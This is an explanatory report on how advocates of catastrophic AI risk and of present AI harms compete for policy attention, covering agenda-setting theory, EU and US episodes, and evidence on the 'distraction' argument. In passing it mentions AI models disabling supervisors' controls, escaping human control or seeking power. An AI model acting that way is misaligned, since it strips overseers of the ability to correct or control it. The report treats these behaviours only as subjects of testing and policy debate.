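# How Advocates Get Catastrophic AI Risk Heard in National Policy

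## The contest for government attention on AI

Governments began to write policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in earnest in the late 2010s, as software that learns from data spread through hiring, policing, lending and medicine. Two groups of advocates have pressed them to act since then. AI safety advocates prioritize catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or very large-scale damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. This includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. AI ethics advocates prioritize the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and lost work. This report calls these present harms, though much of the literature calls them "near-term" harms. Both groups want a share of limited government time, staff and legislation. Until 2023, most official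 documents on AI dealt with present harms.

### The two agendas

A bias audit of hiring software is a typical demand on the ethics side. An outside auditor counts what share of each group of applicants the program selects, then divides each share by the highest group's share. If the program passes 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires a yearly bias audit and makes employers publish a summary, though it sets no ratio that a program must reach. Advocates can make the case for such a law without forecasting anything, because the applicants and records already exist.

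Safety advocates ask that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, be tested before release. Testers might try to get a model to guide a novice through making a pathogen, or check whether it disables its supervisors' controls. If the model fails, the developer would add safeguards or withhold it. This case is harder to make to a busy minister because the disaster has not happened and laboratory results are only indirect evidence of what would happen outside the lab.

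Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace many of the disputes between AI safety and AI ethics advocates to different estimates of how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Safety advocates generally think that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while ethics advocates consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to focus on protecting the most people, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues stress that many people fit neither description.

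Philosophers also dispute the estimate itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It also holds that so much political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument.

The researchers behind the two agendas seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category. Keywords are a crude way to sort researchers, though, and the pattern may not hold among lobbyists.

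AI ethics and AI safety research overlap more in subject matter than in the people who do the work. Ethics researchers want automated decisions that the affected person can understand, and safety researchers want to see what goes on inside a model. Roytburg and Miller point out that both are working on the same problem of opacity. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) lists policy areas where the two groups could support the same measure for different reasons: military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and limits on systems that covertly steer citizens' behaviour. Such limits protect privacy and autonomy now, and they also address the long-term worry that one generation might use AI to lock in its own values for all later ones. Bias audits and pre-release tests also both depend on an examiner with access to the system and an authority able to act on the findings.

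Some organisations say they care about both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously, according to Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), but objects when "superintelligence" (AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks) draws outsized attention while existing models already need governing. Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms is disputed, but Stix and Maas worried that if advocates for the two concerns compete for attention as though one side's gain were the other's loss, officials may see them as two interest groups rather than one body of experts.

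### How an issue reaches the agenda

The standard account of how governments come to take up a subject is that of the political scientist John Kingdon, who set it out in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently of each other:

- **Problems.** Events, statistics or complaints persuade officials that a condition is a problem and that government should deal with it.
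- **Policies.** Specialists work up proposals, often for years, and the ones that survive are technically workable and affordable.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of public mood and pressure from organised interests make leaders more or less willing to act.

An issue rises on the government's agenda when the three streams meet during a "policy window", which is usually short. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes the people who bring the streams together, Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", as individuals who invest time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Much of their work is preparation, because a proposal that takes two years to draft is of little use if drafting starts when the window opens.

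A disaster opens a window only under certain conditions. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that the effect of a crisis depends on how clear its causes are, whether the public already cares, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal meet, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether anything passes. In one recent version, which Signé also reviews, the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, and a different set of people must then bargain over the content. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, likewise distinguish attention, which can jump overnight, from policy, which changes sharply only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem.

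Public alarm about AI may do less to move legislators than advocates hope. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, summarised by Signé, compared public discussion of AI on social media with the attention AI received in the US Congress. Congressional attention followed public attention only when people discussed AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such effect, even though legislators were becoming more interested in ethics on their own.

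One weakness of Kingdon's scheme is that it is easy to apply after the fact. DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. The scheme is better for identifying what a campaign lacked than for predicting which campaign will win.

### Five levels of representation

"Getting a hearing" can mean anything from a sentence in a speech to a law with fines. The table lists five levels, with an example of each for catastrophic risk.

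| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official text or speech names the risk | Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of highly general AI whose goals do not match people's |
| Access | Advocates put their case directly to officials or sit on an advisory group | The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wanted long-term risks on the record, sat on the EU's expert group on AI |
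| Staff | People who know the subject and give it weight work inside the policy process | Charlotte Stix, who has written on long-term AI risk, coordinated the same EU group |
| Official body | A public institution has the risk as part of its standing job | Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models |
| Binding rule | The law obliges someone to reduce the risk | The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks |

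This yardstick was devised for this report and is not an established measure in political science. Reaching a lower level does not guarantee reaching a higher one, and campaigns can skip levels or lose ground. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites its passage as a sign of the subject's growing influence, but the governor vetoed the bill and no rule resulted. The levels also measure only how far a concern has advanced through government, not whether it is sound.

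### Present harms held the agenda first

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, and 42 countries signed up to them. The principles call for inclusive growth, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency, robust and safe systems, and accountability. "Safe" means that a system works properly in use and under foreseeable misuse. The principles are not legally binding, and they do not mention extinction or loss of control.

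The EU had by then had a sharper argument. In 2018 the European Commission convened a 52-member High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, dated 18 December 2018, listed "critical concerns" that were mostly about the present or near future: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. A fifth item, "potential longer-term concerns", mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI able to handle any intellectual task) that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that such an AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

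The draft described these scenarios as speculative and possibly very unlikely, but recommended keeping them in view and spending resources on reducing the uncertainty because the harm could be very high. The request was mild, but the draft itself called the passage "highly controversial" among the members and said they had not agreed on it.

The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, say much less about long-term concerns than the draft did. A short paragraph says that these concerns call for regular assessment, but it omits the draft's explanation of what might go wrong and its call to invest resources. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article includes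 no comment from either, and it overstates the cut by describing the section as gone except for the footnote. The philosopher Metzinger likewise wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in an op-ed excerpted in translation in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, although the short paragraph remained.

Ethics advocates lost ground in the same document, to different opponents. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops, they proposed bans on uses including citizen scoring and automated facial identification. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then got the term removed. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while ethics experts held four and consumer and civil rights organisations held ten. Metzinger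 (2019) told a European Parliament panel that March that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines.

Most of this account comes from people who lost the argument. One of them, the mathematician Olle Häggström, had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use. Yet in a blog post the day after the guidelines came out, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström endorsed Metzinger's judgement that they were still the best in the world on their subject.

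Later events show how little a seat on an advisory group can secure. The digital rights organisation Access Now urged the Commission, in *Algorithmic accountability*, to set the red lines that the experts had not. The experts turned their guidelines into a checklist which, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, developers can use to assess themselves. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, some members asked why they had worked for a year and a half only to see their detailed proposals mostly ignored, as ethicists from the group recalled in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission did propose a binding AI Act in April 2021. The proposal treated hiring software as high-risk and banned some social scoring, but had no provisions for general-purpose models.

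The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint, which has no legal force, sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. Its examples come from areas such as health care, lending and employment.

Kingdon's streams partly explain why present harms got more attention than catastrophic risk. Present harms had already caused public incidents. Stix and Maas credit high-profile cases of discrimination, opacity and surveillance with driving shifts in AI policy, and mention the backlash against a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves. Reformers could also borrow remedies from discrimination and data protection law. Catastrophic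 risk had no comparable incident, and there were few tests for it that a regulator could have ordered. Before 2023, official documents had mentioned it and its advocates had some access to government. Present harms had been the subject of whole official documents and had led to a few binding local rules, but at national level their advocates had won far more statements of principle than laws. Then Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI for November 2023.

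### The other contestants

Companies have more resources than either group of advocates. Research that Signé reviews describes the largest technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in all of Kingdon's streams at once. They highlight some AI problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of existential risk can serve these firms by making their products look powerful and by encouraging rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. National security officials tend to see AI as a contest with rival states. A commission that the US Congress set up in 2018 concluded in 2021 that the country was unprepared to compete with China in AI, and it mainly recommended more investment and faster adoption. Others want little regulation of any kind. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses the investor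 Marc Andreessen to represent "accelerationism", the view that society gains most when AI develops fast and government stays out of the way. It compares his writing about AI's future with texts from an existential-risk institute and a present-harms institute, and treats all three as serious influences on the policy debate.

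## The claim that catastrophe warnings crowd out present harms

Many AI ethics advocates argue that warnings of AI catastrophe harmfully draw attention and resources away from people whom AI systems already hurt. Philosophers call this the distraction argument, and it predates the public alarm of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, and experts in the 2022 interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues.

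The argument combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. First, people who hear warnings about extinction might worry less about discrimination or lost work. Second, the warnings might draw money and talent away from research and campaigns on present harms. Third, they might use up legislative time. Fourth, they might give company chiefs moral authority, so that they advise governments as experts on the dangers of their own products. A survey can test the first claim, but it cannot show how ministers spend their time.

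### The critics' case

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it within three days. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors promptly rejected the letter.

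In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce.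 They also wanted the people most affected, including migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

The complaint that the letter addressed no ongoing harm is slightly overstated. The letter mentioned economic and political disruption, especially to democracy, as the reply itself notes. The four objected to the suggestion that society should adapt to this disruption.

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that company laboratories produce poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden in 2023 as toothless. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that a technology's greatest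 risks come from the people who control it.

The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Coxon's warning had created "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic". They asked in the subtitle, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, made a similar case in Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, added that Congress should restore the in-house technology advisers it abolished in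 1995.

Existing law works best where someone can point to an injury and to the company that caused it, and using it requires no new vote in a divided legislature. It works less well against catastrophic risk, because courts and regulators mostly act after the damage, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what it is worth. Competition law is also a point of direct conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested allowing the largest AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, which Wimbish and Dayen call "cartelization". For people who fear a race between laboratories, such an agreement may be the only way to slow down without one company losing to the others.

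### The premises of the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
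3. AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their proposals at possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would then distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction warnings caused this growth, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. Executives are also prominent in AI policy debates, but their money has made them prominent in policy debates in many industries. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms.

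They found little sign that companies steer debate towards the future. Their examples date from 2024, when Google withdrew an image generator over biased and inaccurate pictures and OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. This part of the analysis is now out of date, because by mid-September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all publicly called for a slowdown, citing existential risk. Among politicians, the authors cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047.

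They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention and money are not always zero-sum. Rules against current harms may also reduce existential risk. But they allow for "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about biased outputs might spend a research budget on cleaning training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider a waste.

The observations about money and executives largely hold, the causal claims lack support, and the link to distraction holds only in particular cases. The lack of support doesn't show that the claims are false, because nobody had run a study that could detect most of these effects. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

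### Public attention

The best evidence on any of the four claims concerns ordinary citizens. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

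The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them ("capability"), how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

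The table shows the effect of the existential headlines relative to the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted P value corrects for this, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
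| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
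| Immediate risks: impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If warnings crowded out present harms, ratings of immediate risks should fall. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh fell in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which had no British participants, did not reproduce the drop. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

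In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, far less than people see in months of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of risk a nine, so the scales did not force them to choose. Most importantly, the experiments measured citizens' concern, not how ministers use their time. Schiff's finding about Congress and social media suggests that one can change without the other.

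Search data give weaker support to the same conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Interest in AI ethics rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures normally vary) and interest in algorithmic bias by half of one. Interest in lethal autonomous weapons fell by half. Searches about copyright rose considerably, but in a model that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk went with slightly fewer about copyright. The analyst, who works in AI governance and leans towards AI safety, called this weak evidence because unmeasured events could drive both sets of searches.

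Extinction warnings may also hold too little of the public's attention to displace much else. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, concludes that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

### Money and talent

One claim critics make about money is that warnings attract investment to AI companies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that it deserves unprecedented investment. The events of September 2026 fit this claim poorly in the short run. AI shares fell in the days after the warnings, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing, citing safety. Wimbish and Dayen suspect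 that the companies really wanted to slow down because of their heavy spending. Even if the warnings do bring in investors, the money would not necessarily have gone to work on present harms otherwise.

Grants made in the months after the 2023 extinction warnings show no sign that funders moved away from ethics groups. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. However, this evidence covers only a few prominent recipients in a single year, and foundations often plan grants many months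 ahead. The figures also don't show what ethics groups would have received without the extinction warnings.

The main evidence on talent is Roytburg and Miller's study of how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of randomly chosen pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict, but not enormously so.

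Their claim that contact between the sides depends on a few people needs more caution. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The share is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the network's general shape. Among authors with at least two papers, 51.0% had used vocabulary from both fields. In an essay that OODA Loop republished, a critic of the safety side rejects talk of a "schism" as ahistorical.

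The separation between safety and ethics researchers does not mean that safety crowds out ethics. If anything, two groups that rarely work together have fewer chances to hire each other's staff. Newcomers choosing a field matter most here, but the network analysis leaves out most of them because it excludes anyone with only one paper. The combined number of safety and ethics papers in the sample rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, according to the later version of Roytburg and Miller's paper. That growth makes it less likely that one field expanded only by taking researchers from the other, though ethics could still have lost share. Roytburg and Miller decline to take a position on the distraction argument.

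### Legislative time

Of the four claims, the one about legislative time describes the most plausible trade-off, because a legislature has a fixed number of days, while research funding can grow. The evidence is mixed.

The British summit of November 2023 comes closest to a confirmed case of crowding out. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Civil society groups protested in an open letter that the summit had sidelined them. The government said it did not mean to minimise present harms, but thought existing international processes and domestic policy were better suited to addressing them. The summit was held because of the warnings, so it did not necessarily take time away from anything else.

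President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills is weak evidence of how hard anyone worked to pass them.

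Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay against making extinction a priority, later decided he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He said so in 2025, in response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, and added that he had thought so for over a year. He considered individual opinion separately from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared effect had not occurred in either. In his view, safety and ethics advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

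Congress's reaction to Coxon shows the competition for time more directly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported for Axios that dozens of members called for urgent action. Proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a special select committee. But the House of Representatives had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. The AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled was a narrow one on data centres.

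That week, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for executives, and found it suspicious that they raised it just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Whatever the executives wanted, the data-centre bill kept its place and the catastrophe bills got none, which fits poorly with Lennard's accusation. Catastrophe warnings might still compete with present harms for staff time. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do it for them. A member who thinks that way might also have little staff time for algorithmic discrimination.

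### Moral authority

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that AI CEOs market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to suit the companies they are meant to govern. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly describes the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed.

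The historical part of this claim is doubtful. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. But executives can still benefit from an idea they did not invent. In September 2026 Wimbish and Dayen cited signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body, which is the kind of outcome Gebru had in mind. Some legislators treat the companies' views as a reason to act. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, told Solender that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry", though he was arguing for legislation rather than self-regulation.

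Other politicians were suspicious. Republicans in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) dismissed the warnings as a money grab. The senior Democrat who spoke to Solender said people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. Executives have access to government, but nobody has separated the influence they gain by warning of disaster from the influence they already had through wealth and control of the technology.

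A subtler worry is that the language of "safe AI" could narrow what campaigners can ask for. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* draws a comparison with criminal justice, where many reformers ended up arguing about how fairly the system handled each person instead of challenging the system. Activists who adopt the language of "safe AI" might likewise be limited to audits and risk assessments, unable to contest the extraction of data and labour. This is a prediction, and it would apply to the ethics side's own bias audits as much as to tests of frontier models.

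### The reverse complaint

Safety advocates, for their part, complain that concern for present harms has kept catastrophic risk off the agenda. Their clearest example is the dispute over long-term concerns in the EU's expert group. Roytburg and Miller note that UNESCO's influential recommendations on AI ethics do not address long-term catastrophic risks.

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how public bodies judge risks, objects to pushing the question aside like this. The editorial asks for less attention to one danger for the sake of another, which is what critics object to in catastrophe warnings. Its defenders would answer that the two cases differ because present harms are certain, but that answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is the original disagreement.

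Some safety advocates say that ethics campaigns turned the Trump administration against the word "safety", so that officials stopped listening before they had heard about loss of control. Their evidence is anecdotal. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about immediate harms, but their article reports only the effects of headlines about existential risk, so it does not settle the matter. For most of the period before 2023, the lack of incidents and usable tests explains the neglect of catastrophic risk at least as well as any opposition from ethics advocates.

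### What is shown for each claim

| Warnings take... | State of the evidence | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Three experiments found no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Exposure over months, and questions that force people to choose |
| Money and talent | No sign of loss in early grants or in total research output; no study has tracked movement between the fields | Grants and first jobs, year by year, since 2023 |
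| Legislative time | A lopsided agenda at one summit; no general displacement shown in the United States | Counts of hearings, drafting hours and floor time |
| Moral authority | Executives have access and some legislators cite them, while others discount their warnings | Records of official meetings and witnesses before and after major warnings |

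## Public warnings by scientists and company staff

Few legislators can work out for themselves whether a future AI system might escape human control, but they can assess the people who say it might. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, describes how a layperson who cannot follow a technical argument can still judge experts by asking how many others agree with them, what credentials they hold, whether they stand to gain, and how good their past judgements were. An open letter with famous signatories shows legislators how many experts agree and what their credentials are. It shows much less about whether the signatories stand to gain, and opponents of AI warnings have mostly attacked them on that point.

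Signatures also protect a politician who repeats the claim. Commentators call the range of positions that a politician can safely hold the "Overton window". Human extinction through AI lay mostly outside that window for years, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI researchers and followers of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) discussed it, but senators hardly ever did. On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted one researcher's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

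### The letters and hearings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter two days before that briefing. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. They asked laboratories to stop voluntarily and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Some early signatures were fake, which was embarrassing because the letter relied heavily on its signers' reputations. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk was already setting up his own AI company.

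Politicians were more receptive to the letter. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with a letter. They disagreed with some of the more alarmist passages, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and asked for an international summit. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told the Guardian that September that the pause letter had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to the US Senate's hearings and the coming British summit. But he was judging his own campaign, and some hearings would probably have taken place without any letter, because ChatGPT had become a worldwide success only months before it.

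By early May 2023, worries about AI had "suddenly seized Washington", as Sam Hammond wrote in Politico Magazine, and the White House had called in company chiefs to question them about safety. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence from 2015 in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind, a more familiar problem than extinction. Altman answered about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He also proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

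On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. Newspapers presented the warning as expert opinion, as in the Washington Post's *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* (Verma, 2023).

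The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The organisers also wanted experts who privately worried about extinction to see how many others did. A short statement helped with both aims, because people who disagreed about every remedy could still sign it. It also committed signatories to nothing, so company chiefs could endorse it and keep building the technology. The pause letter had asked companies to halt some of their work, and none of those three chiefs had signed it.

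Politicians began to repeat the claim almost at once. Rishi Sunak said the next day that the British government was looking at it "very carefully". In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament. Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified at another hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei said that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That autumn Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios".

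The warnings of 2023 led to official mentions and direct access to senators within a few months, but Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk. IBM, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a loose lobbying campaign that presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. By 2024 some of the lawmakers who had sounded most worried were toning down their statements.

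### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The organisers also recruited signers from well outside computer science, including Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Barack Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan.

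Bannon and Beck are not experts in machine learning, but their signatures showed Republicans that the position was safe to hold, much as Rice's did for Democrats. The scientists supplied the expertise. Like the pause letter, the statement called for something specific and did not get the signatures of the heads of the leading AI companies, which had made the 2023 sentence so newsworthy.

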